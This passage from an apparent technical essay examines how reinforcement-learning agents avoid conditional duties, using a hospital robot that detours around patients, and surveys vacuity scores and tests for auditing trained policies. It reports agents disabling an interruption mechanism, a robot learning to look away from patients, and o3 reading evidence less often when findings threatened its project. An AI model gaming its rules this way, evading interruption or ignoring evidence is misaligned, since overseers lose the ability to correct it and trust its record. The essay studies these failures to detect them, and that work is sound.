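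Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as ethical, meaning those with the smallest expected penalty. Multiplying the penalty by ten multiplies every policy's expected penalty by ten, so the order of the policies stays the same, and a penalty of 1 works as well as any other. The hospital robot is then in the same position as the law-abiding tram. Neither stopping nor taking the detour incurs a penalty, so the robot takes the detour because it earns more.

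Neufeld tested the method on a small Pac-Man board where the rules forbade eating the ghost, although it was worth 200 points. An ordinary agent ate 0.85 ghosts per game and won 68.5% of its games. The norm-guided agent ate 0.14 and won 82%. Neufeld also tried a supervisor that blocked forbidden moves during play. With it, the ordinary agent ate no ghosts but won only 46.6% of its games, because it had never learned to plan around the blocks. Combining the supervisor with norm-guided training almost eliminated ghost-eating and produced the most wins, 86.3%.

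To show the advantage of training, Neufeld gives the example of a car that must not enter a private road. A car that learns of the prohibition only at the entrance has to turn back, whereas one that learned of it in training chooses another route from the start. But the same foresight also leads the robot to go around the patient.

### Avoidance as the designer's aim

Designers sometimes want an agent to avoid triggers. Suppose one norm requires B given A, another forbids B given A, and the first takes priority. Under Neufeld's method, an agent that does B when A holds counts as compliant, although it has broken the lower-ranking norm. Neufeld considers adding a smaller penalty for this, to give the agent an incentive to avoid situations where the norms conflict. In effect, the penalty would build Marcus's advice to avoid conflicts of duty into the agent's reward signal.

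Penalising the agent for every conflict would be unfair, however. Neufeld's example is a driver who has to speed because a child in the car is dying. A penalty makes sense when the agent's own actions led to the conflict, but not when the conflict was out of its control. Neufeld left the problem of telling these cases apart to later work.

Avoidance is also welcome in an experiment from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024), in which a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. The drone may fly over a playground only if it visits a checkpoint, where its cargo is inspected for safety. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read this rule in its wide-scope form, as "avoid the playground or visit the checkpoint". They found a policy for each option and kept the one with the higher expected value. Avoiding the playground had an expected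 value of just under 120, and visiting the checkpoint had one of less than 40, so the drone avoided the playground. This is unobjectionable because the rule is there to protect the children.

However, the size of the gap was mostly due to the drone's policy having no memory, rather than to children or safety. Without memory, the drone couldn't switch to the quick route over the playground after visiting the checkpoint. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that visiting the checkpoint would have been the better option if the drone could have switched. An agent may therefore avoid a trigger only because of a limitation in its design.

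The rule's exact wording also leaves a loophole. Its trigger is a probability of at least 75% that the drone flies over the playground, so a drone with a 74% chance would not trigger it. The policy in the experiment kept well away from this loophole, but an optimiser working from the formula alone might find it.

### Alcaraz's definition and tests

The methods described so far were not meant to prevent avoidance. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem, and a chapter of Alcaraz's thesis develops the work further. The chapter is about avoiding an obligation by bringing about an exception to it, as the tram does.

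By Alcaraz's definition, an agent's step is norm avoidance if an exception has defeated the norm, the agent does not do what the norm demands, and the agent has no excuse. There are two possible excuses:

- something other than the agent caused the exception, and no fully compliant path leads to the agent's goal;
- the exception arose on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force.

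Read literally, the definition requires both excuses at once, but the test cases make sense only if either is enough.

The agent also needs a way to work out who caused an exception. Let Q_D(*s*, *a*, *n*) be the agent's estimate for the defeat of norm *n* if it takes action *a* in state *s*, running from −1 for certain defeat to 0 for none. The agent is responsible for the defeat if it takes *a* although some available action *x* was less likely to lead to it:

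Q_D(*s*, *x*, *n*) > Q_D(*s*, *a*, *n*).

Ordinary Q-values add up over time, so an agent on a longer path would look more responsible only because the exception lasted for more steps. Alcaraz therefore uses the lowest value on the path instead of the sum. The standard is strict because it compares the agent with the most careful choice available and counts even small differences.

Alcaraz proposes three methods, each of which applies a list of criteria in strict order:

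- **Lex** minimises violations, then failures to comply with norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two criteria before reward. It maximises the number of goals reached, and then minimises failures to comply with any norm, whoever defeated it.
- **Lex-O** works like Lex-C, but it disregards a failure to comply if the agent defeated the norm on a compliant path that was optimal for reaching one of its goals.

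The test environments are tiny and deterministic. They vary in whether the agent or something else defeats the norm, whether a compliant path to the goal exists, and whether the agent has a second goal that gives it an innocent reason to bring about the exception. Two of the eight combinations are impossible because an agent can't defeat a norm on the way to a second goal if something else has already defeated it. In the table, "yes" means the agent behaved as Alcaraz thinks it should.

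| Case | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's only route | drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An obstacle blocks the road, but a longer route is open | take the longer route | no | no | yes | yes |
| An energy agent can use less than the optimum so that it may buy more | use the optimum and don't buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
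| The energy agent uses less because it shares with neighbours | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram can wait for passengers and then speed | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A tram is at a busy stop, where waiting serves a second goal | wait, keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

An agent that only maximises reward gets one of the six cases right, Lex gets four, Lex-C five and Lex-O all six. Lex fails when a longer route is open, because the obstacle, not the car, defeated the norm. Driving on the pavement then counts neither as a violation nor as the car's own doing, so the car takes the pavement, which is shorter and favoured by the reward. Lex-C corrects this by preferring the more compliant of two paths to the same goal.

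Lex and Lex-C fail when the energy agent shares with its neighbours, because they count it as responsible for the exception. As a result, the agent shares but doesn't buy. Lex-O lets it buy, because sharing is a goal in its own right. Alcaraz recommends Lex-C to anyone who thinks the agent shouldn't benefit from the exception even in this case.

### Where the mitigations fail

Six hand-built cases can show that the criteria draw the right distinctions, but not that agents will learn them in a realistic environment. Alcaraz offers no guarantee that an agent trained this way never avoids a norm, and leaves open whether the thesis's approach to norms works with neural networks. Lex-C and Lex-O also need someone to label the goals. When outcomes depend partly on chance, an agent, like the car in the garage, may make large sacrifices to reduce a small risk of non-compliance. Alcaraz suggests a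 tolerance margin for designers willing to accept some risk.

Agents could also avoid norms together. If two agents each bring about the exception that frees the other, neither has defeated its own norm. This is similar to the case of the two doctors who each disconnect one of their practice's phone lines. Alcaraz leaves the problem to future research.

Lex-O has another weakness that the tests don't reveal. It checks whether sharing energy is one of the agent's goals, but not whether the agent would have shared without the prospect of buying. An agent that learns from reward may well come to share because sharing leads to a profitable purchase, and Lex-O treats it the same as an agent that shares out of altruism. Alcaraz argues that artificial agents, unlike people, can't have insincere or instrumental intentions, but this agent's reason for sharing would be instrumental. Because Lex-O checks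 only whether something is a goal, a designer who labels many goals gives the agent many ways to excuse an exception.

The hospital robot example shows the most important gap for conditional duties. Alcaraz distinguishes a *defeated* norm, whose condition holds but which an exception overrides, from a *non-activated* norm, whose condition is false. Norm avoidance applies only to defeated norms. On the detour the robot never passes a patient, so its duty to stop is non-activated. The detour reaches the same goal without violating a norm or failing to comply with a defeated one. Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O therefore all choose the route by reward, and the robot takes the detour.

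Rewording the duty reverses this result. Suppose the rule is "stop once on every delivery, except on a route without patients". If the robot takes the detour, it now brings about the exception and doesn't stop. It is responsible for the exception because the norm would have stayed in force if it had taken the corridor. All three methods then send it down the corridor. The two wordings allow and forbid the same conduct, but only the second makes the detour count as avoidance.

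A designer shouldn't rewrite every trigger as an exception, though. Under the new wording, the robot is also responsible if it takes a patient-free route because that route is shorter. Since the robot puts avoiding responsibility ahead of reward, it would go any distance to pass a patient. That may suit a robot that looks for people who have fallen, but not one that only has to avoid bumping into them.

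### Would a stit constraint condemn the detour?

Another approach drops penalties and allows only policies that satisfy a formula. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this with a probabilistic form of stit logic. The reward represents the agent's mission, such as making deliveries, and the formula represents its norms. For example, a formula might require a probability of at least 0.9 that the agent reaches its goal without entering a hazard.

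Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula. In each state, it discards actions that would lower the probability of satisfying the formula below the threshold, then switches to the most rewarding remaining action if that increases the policy's value. They prove that the resulting policy satisfies the formula and that no single permitted change can improve it. It may still not be the best permitted policy overall. On a model with six states, the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs, even with the best setting for random exploration.

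For the hospital robot, the formula could be "with a probability of at least 0.9, the robot delivers without first driving past a patient". A robot that stops for patients satisfies this, and so does one that takes the detour. Suppose the algorithm starts with the policy of taking the corridor and stopping for patients. At the junction, the detour is permitted and is worth 9 instead of 6, so the algorithm switches to it, and the robot now avoids patients instead of stopping for them.

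The logic behind the algorithm doesn't forbid the detour either. As in Horty's account of strategies, an agent's duties depend on which strategy is optimal, so if the delivery reward determines that, the robot even *ought* to take the detour. Makarova and Abbas avoid this by assuming a separate, implicit reward for the norms. Stopping could rank above the detour under that reward, which would make the detour wrong. But nobody writes the implicit reward down. The algorithm receives only the formula, which both policies satisfy, so it can't take any such ranking into account.

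A different formula would rule out the detour. Suppose that, whichever route the robot takes, it must deliver without leaving a patient waiting in the corridor, with a probability of at least 0.9. The trigger is now the patient's presence, which the robot can't control, as in one of the constructions against prevention. If a patient is there, the detour no longer satisfies the formula, so the algorithm discards it and the robot stops. During training, a simulator can record whether a patient is waiting even if the robot never sees one.

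The same change makes ordinary penalties work again. If leaving the patient waiting counts as a violation, the original deduction of 20 applies to the detour too and reduces its value from 9 to −11. Stopping is still worth 6, so the robot learns to stop.

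## Checking whether a trained policy complied or avoided

The hospital robot's designer can predict the detour by comparing the rewards, but a hospital that buys the robot may get only the finished policy and a record of test runs. Suppose the robot must stop whenever it passes a patient, and it has never broken this rule in a thousand runs. It may have stopped for hundreds of patients or gone around them all. Either way there are no violations, so an inspector has to check how the robot satisfied the rule.

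### Vacuity in model checking

Engineers who verify hardware and software have had this problem since the 1990s. In model checking, a program searches a system's possible runs for one that violates a specification. Engineers write the specification in temporal logic, which has operators for time, such as G for "always" and F for "eventually". The textbook example is

G(request → F grant),

or "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a grant". When a system violates the formula, the model checker produces a run that shows the error. When a system satisfies it, most tools produce nothing to show how, as Kupferman and Vardi (2003) point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. But a system whose request button isn't connected to anything also satisfies the formula.

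Such a system satisfies the formula vacuously. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a simple sign of this, which is that a run without requests still passes if you replace "grant" with any other formula. The rule that Uma must burn Sam's house down was true for the same reason. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues formalised vacuity in 1997, and Kupferman and Vardi generalised their work. Commercial model checkers now routinely look for vacuity, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but most of the hand-written checks that developers put around AI agents have no equivalent.

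A disconnected button is an engineer's mistake, but an optimiser can produce the same result as a way of satisfying its specification. Researchers found this when they had programs build systems automatically from specifications of the form "if the environment keeps its assumptions, the system keeps its guarantees". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win the match if no player gets injured, and then injures one.

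In one of their examples, the environment must keep making requests but may not repeat a request before it gets a grant, and the system must grant each request at the next step. If the system never grants anything, the environment has to stop after its first request. This breaks the environment's assumption, so the system satisfies its specification. Bloem and colleagues discuss a stricter standard, under which a system may never prevent the environment from meeting its assumptions. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) shows how to build systems that don't win this way, for a widely used class of specifications. The method helps a designer who starts from the specification, but it doesn't help an inspector judge an existing policy.

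### Two paths across a frozen lake

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, applies vacuity to policies trained by reinforcement learning. The main example is FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani adds a conditional duty: if the agent enters a square marked "act", it must later visit one marked "reset". The whole specification is

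F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. The red path enters "act" and later visits "reset", while the blue path never enters "act". Both satisfy the specification and earn the same reward, so they would get identical results in a standard evaluation.

To tell them apart, Bacchiani asks whether a successful run would still pass if the response were impossible. If nobody can ever reach "reset", then "if act, eventually reset" can be true only if "act" never happens, and the specification becomes

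F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act.

The blue path satisfies this stricter formula, so its success did not depend on the reset. The red path violates the formula, so it needed the reset to succeed.

### The vacuity score and its floor

A trained policy can produce different runs, so Bacchiani turns the test into a probability. Let φ be the specification and φ⁺ the stricter version in which the response is impossible. The conditional vacuity score of a policy is

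V = 1 − Pr(the run violates φ⁺ | the run satisfies φ).

A score of 0 means that the policy performed the required response in every successful run, and a score of 1 means that no successful run required it. If no run succeeds, the score is undefined.

Suppose the hospital robot makes 100 deliveries:

| What happens | Runs | Satisfies the rule | Would pass if stopping were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
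| The robot passes no patient | 76 | yes | yes |
| It passes a patient and stops | 19 | yes | no |
| It passes a patient and drives on | 5 | no | no |

Of the 95 successful runs, 19 depended on the robot's stopping, so V = 1 − 19/95 = 0.8.

The score can be misleading on its own because it leaves out failed runs. If the robot had stopped for only 4 of the 24 patients, there would be 80 successful runs and V would rise to 1 − 4/80 = 0.95, even though the robot met just as many patients. An inspector should therefore also report the trigger rate, the share of all runs in which the trigger occurs. Here it is 24% in both cases.

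A score of 0.8 may also be the lowest any robot could get. Bacchiani therefore computes an environmental floor, V_min, which is the lowest score any policy can have while satisfying the specification with at least a chosen probability. If a patient is in the corridor on every trip, a robot could always take the corridor and stop, so the floor is 0 and the robot's own route accounts for the whole score. If a patient is there on only a quarter of the trips, even a robot that always takes the corridor and always stops scores 0.75, so the floor accounts for nearly all of the 0.8. In FrozenLake, the floor is 0 because the red path is available.

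### Six explanations for the same success

Bacchiani trained agents with three kinds of reward. "Task-only" agents got the ordinary reward for the task. "Sparse" agents got a reward at the end of each run that satisfied the specification. "Shaped" agents got this reward too, with adjustments along the way for moving closer to or further from satisfying it. The audit sorts the results into six regimes:

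| Regime | What the audit finds | Benchmark results |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies differ in vacuity | FrozenLake: the sparse reward led to more vacuous policies |
| Invariance | The clause plays the same role whatever the reward | Taxi: all agents avoided the situation that triggers a maintenance visit. OfficeWorld: all went round the decorations at no cost. Water Tank: sparse and shaped agents all followed the switching rules non-vacuously |
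| Attenuation | Vacuity varies, but the kind of reward doesn't explain it | OfficeWorld: agents fetched coffee and mail in either order, so each order was vacuous in about half the runs |
| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | The policy with the most reward is not the most compliant | Safe Interruptibility: 47 of 50 task-only agents disabled the interruption mechanism, and no sparse or shaped agent did |
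| Learnability or stability split | Only some kinds of reward reliably produce a satisfying policy | Shield SGW9, a grid with bombs: no task-only or sparse agent succeeded in 28 attempts each, and all 28 shaped agents did |
| Ablation hazard | Weakening the clause and retraining is not a valid test | Most clauses in 173 published specifications |

Bacchiani calculates matched excess by comparing each policy's score with the average score of similar policies, those whose probability of satisfying the specification differs by at most 0.02 and whose task reward differs by at most 5% of the possible range. Over 50 training runs in FrozenLake, sparse agents scored 0.237 higher than similar policies on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.145 to 0.325. Shaped agents scored 0.165 lower. Task-only agents scored 0.073 lower, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.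 So the choice of reward affected whether agents triggered the duty, though it didn't affect their success. The finding held when Bacchiani changed the learning algorithm and the size of the rewards, but it comes from a single small environment.

Some failures in the table also went away with longer training. In Whisky-and-Gold, an agent that takes whisky loses control of its later moves, and only 27 of 50 task-only agents reliably avoided the whisky before the longer training. But in Shield SGW9, a million training episodes didn't help the task-only agents.

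Matched excess is one of two regimes that need careful reading when checking for avoidance, because it compares only policies with nearly the same task reward. It works when performing the duty doesn't lower that reward, as in FrozenLake. But the hospital robot earns 9 by taking the detour and would earn 6 by stopping. If the worst possible policy earns 0 and the best 10, policies must be within 0.5 of each other to be compared. The comparison would therefore exclude the robot that stops, even though the lower reward for stopping is the reason to avoid patients.

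The invariance label has the opposite problem. Bacchiani assigns it when the floor shows that the environment fixes the clause's role, or when agents behave alike under every training method. But three hospital robots, each trained with a different reward, might all take the detour although each could have stopped. Bacchiani advises against crediting the learner with the result in this regime, which could lead an inspector to overlook what all three had learned. Agreement between training methods is therefore not enough for a conditional duty, because only the floor can show that the environment left no alternative.

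### Why weakening the rule and retraining can mislead

Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, training again and comparing the policies can fail to show whether the clause influenced training. Suppose every run that satisfies a strong specification also satisfies a weak one, and some policy satisfies the strong one with probability 1. Then that policy is optimal under both.

The sparse reward depends only on whether a run satisfies the specification, so a policy that always satisfies it earns the maximum. A policy that always satisfies the strong specification also always satisfies the weak one, so it earns the maximum under either. In Bacchiani's version of the shaped reward, the adjustments made during a run cancel out, except for a term that depends on whether the run succeeded, so the same policies are optimal.

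In FrozenLake, the red and blue paths are both optimal with or without the reset clause. If both rounds of training happen to end on the blue path, the experimenter will see no difference and may miss a real influence. If one ends on red and the other on blue, the difference may come only from how the learner breaks ties.

Screening can rule out many clauses for this test before anyone trains an agent. Bacchiani examined 4,526 parts of 173 published specifications. For 3,482 of them, weakening the part gave the same formula as weakening another part. For 1,297, including some of the same parts, the whole specification depended directly on the part. Only 631, or 14%, passed the screening.

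A better experiment uses two mutually exclusive objectives. Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit the "act" square and 50 to avoid it, and both groups could earn the same task reward. Every agent achieved its own objective, and the groups spent their time in different places (a distance of 0.618, which would rarely exceed 0.026 by chance).

### What a high score leaves open

*Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues) notes that engineers don't regard every vacuity they find as a problem. Vacuous compliance with a conditional duty isn't always a problem either. A robot may score 1 because the corridor happened to be empty, because it avoided something it ought to avoid, or because it dodged its duty.

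Under the rule "if the robot knocks somebody over, it must call a nurse", a good robot scores 1 because it never knocks anyone over. Bacchiani advises choosing the less vacuous of two equally successful policies, or retraining towards it, but here that would favour a robot that knocks people over. The score doesn't show whether avoiding the trigger is required, allowed or wrong, so the inspector has to decide that first.

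To rule out luck, the inspector can trigger the obligation by closing the detour and putting a patient in the corridor. If the robot drives on, its clean record was no evidence that it would comply. If it stops, it can comply, but it may still avoid patients whenever the detour is open.

The inspector should also check that a robot which passes the test can do its ordinary work, because a robot with a flat battery can pass simply by never driving past a patient. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark for the software around coding agents, has a test in which the agent tries to read a file outside its workspace through a link. The software passes if the file's contents don't reach the model, so software that can't read any file, or that refuses all links, including legitimate ones, also passes. *Doc2Harness* therefore adds positive controls, which check that the software still does what it should.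 If a control fails, the pass counts as a failure.

### Changing the costs and watching the route

The inspector can find out why a robot takes the detour by changing one possible reason at a time. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on this idea. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer prefer its action once another action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

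In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its route. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

For the robot, the outcome is meeting no patients, which the inspector can guarantee by clearing the corridor. A robot that avoids patients only to save time would then return to the corridor, but so would one that avoids them for their safety. The inspector can distinguish the two with a further test that leaves the patients in place but removes the time lost by stopping.

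Three robots all use the detour, and a patient is in the corridor on every trip. As before, a delivery adds 10 to the reward, stopping subtracts 4 and driving past a patient subtracts 20. Bold figures show where the corridor becomes the better route.

| Why the robot takes the detour | Detour | Corridor as it is | Corridor with free stops | Corridor without patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping is expensive | 9 | 6 | **10** | **10** |
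| Its camera misses one patient in ten | 9 | 4.4 | 8 | **10** |
| The detour is shorter | 11 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

When stopping carries no penalty, the first robot's trigger rate rises from 0 to 100%, while the other two still meet nobody. Clearing the corridor of people then distinguishes the robot with the poor camera from the one that prefers the shorter route. In that test, the inspector has to watch which route each robot takes, because the trigger rate is zero on both routes.

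Adding a penalty for taking the detour is a less informative test. The first robot returns to the corridor when the added penalty exceeds 3, the second when it exceeds 4.6 and the third when it exceeds 5. The third robot has the most innocent reason for taking the detour, so an inspector who used this test alone would suspect the wrong robot. The test does show how much reward a robot would give up to stay on the detour, and repeating it without a penalty for stopping shows how much of that is due to the duty. The third robot then returns at an added penalty of 1 instead of 5. It therefore prefers the current detour even without the duty, but it too would avoid patients if the detour were slightly longer than the corridor.

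These tests usually require the manufacturer to retrain the robot after each change, because a finished policy doesn't respond to costs it can't observe. Retraining is a fair test here because one route is strictly better in every cell of the table. If stops were free and this made the two routes equally good, the robot's choice would again depend on tie-breaking.

With a language model, the inspector can change the prompt instead, but this may alter more than the inspector intended. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the mention may have made it more cautious, so the refusal does not establish that it had first translated them in order to teach the user.

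### Judging a policy after the event

When nobody can retrain the agent, the inspector can compare its behaviour with the best and worst that any policy could have done. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use two measures. Let P be the probability that the agent brings about some event, and let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve. Then

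- scope of agency = P_max − P_min;
- intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

A high quotient is evidence of intention only if the scope is also large, since otherwise the agent had little influence on the event.

Their test case is a car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. In the original scenario the quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18. They therefore generated similar scenarios with different road conditions, visibility and pedestrian behaviour. Over 21 scenarios, the quotient was 0.86 and the scope 0.52, above their thresholds of 0.75 and 0.5. A second driving policy had a quotient of 0.14, which they took as evidence against intention. A third policy's quotient was still 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and they reached no conclusion.

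The same measures work for avoidance if the event is "the robot delivers without passing a patient". Suppose the most evasive policy manages this on every trip, the least evasive on 20% of trips, and the robot on 92%. The scope is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the quotient is (0.92 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.9, which counts as evidence of intention. But a robot that always takes the detour because it is shorter has a quotient of 1. A high quotient shows that the robot had a choice and behaved much as an avoider would, but not that it aimed to avoid patients. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no access to the agent's beliefs.

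### Patients the robot never detected

All these measures depend on what the record contains. In Bacchiani's audit, a formula can refer to the environment only through labels attached to its states. If the label is "the robot detects a patient", a robot can keep the trigger false by pointing its camera at the wall, just as Uma kept hers false by leaving the door shut. The robot will score high, and its record will look the same as that of a robot in an empty corridor.

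A simulator should therefore record two labels, "a patient is within range" and "the robot detects a patient". The inspector can then calculate what share of the patients within range the robot detects, and check whether that share changes with the penalty for stopping. Suppose the robot detects 90% of them when there is no penalty and 40% when each stop carries a penalty of 4. A faulty camera would miss the same share in both cases, so the robot has probably learned to look away. In Tafveez's experiment with language models, which had a similar design, o3 read the available evidence less often when finding a problem could get its project cancelled.

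Outside a simulator, the hospital would need a source other than the robot's log for the first label, such as a ceiling camera or the nurses' records of where they found patients.
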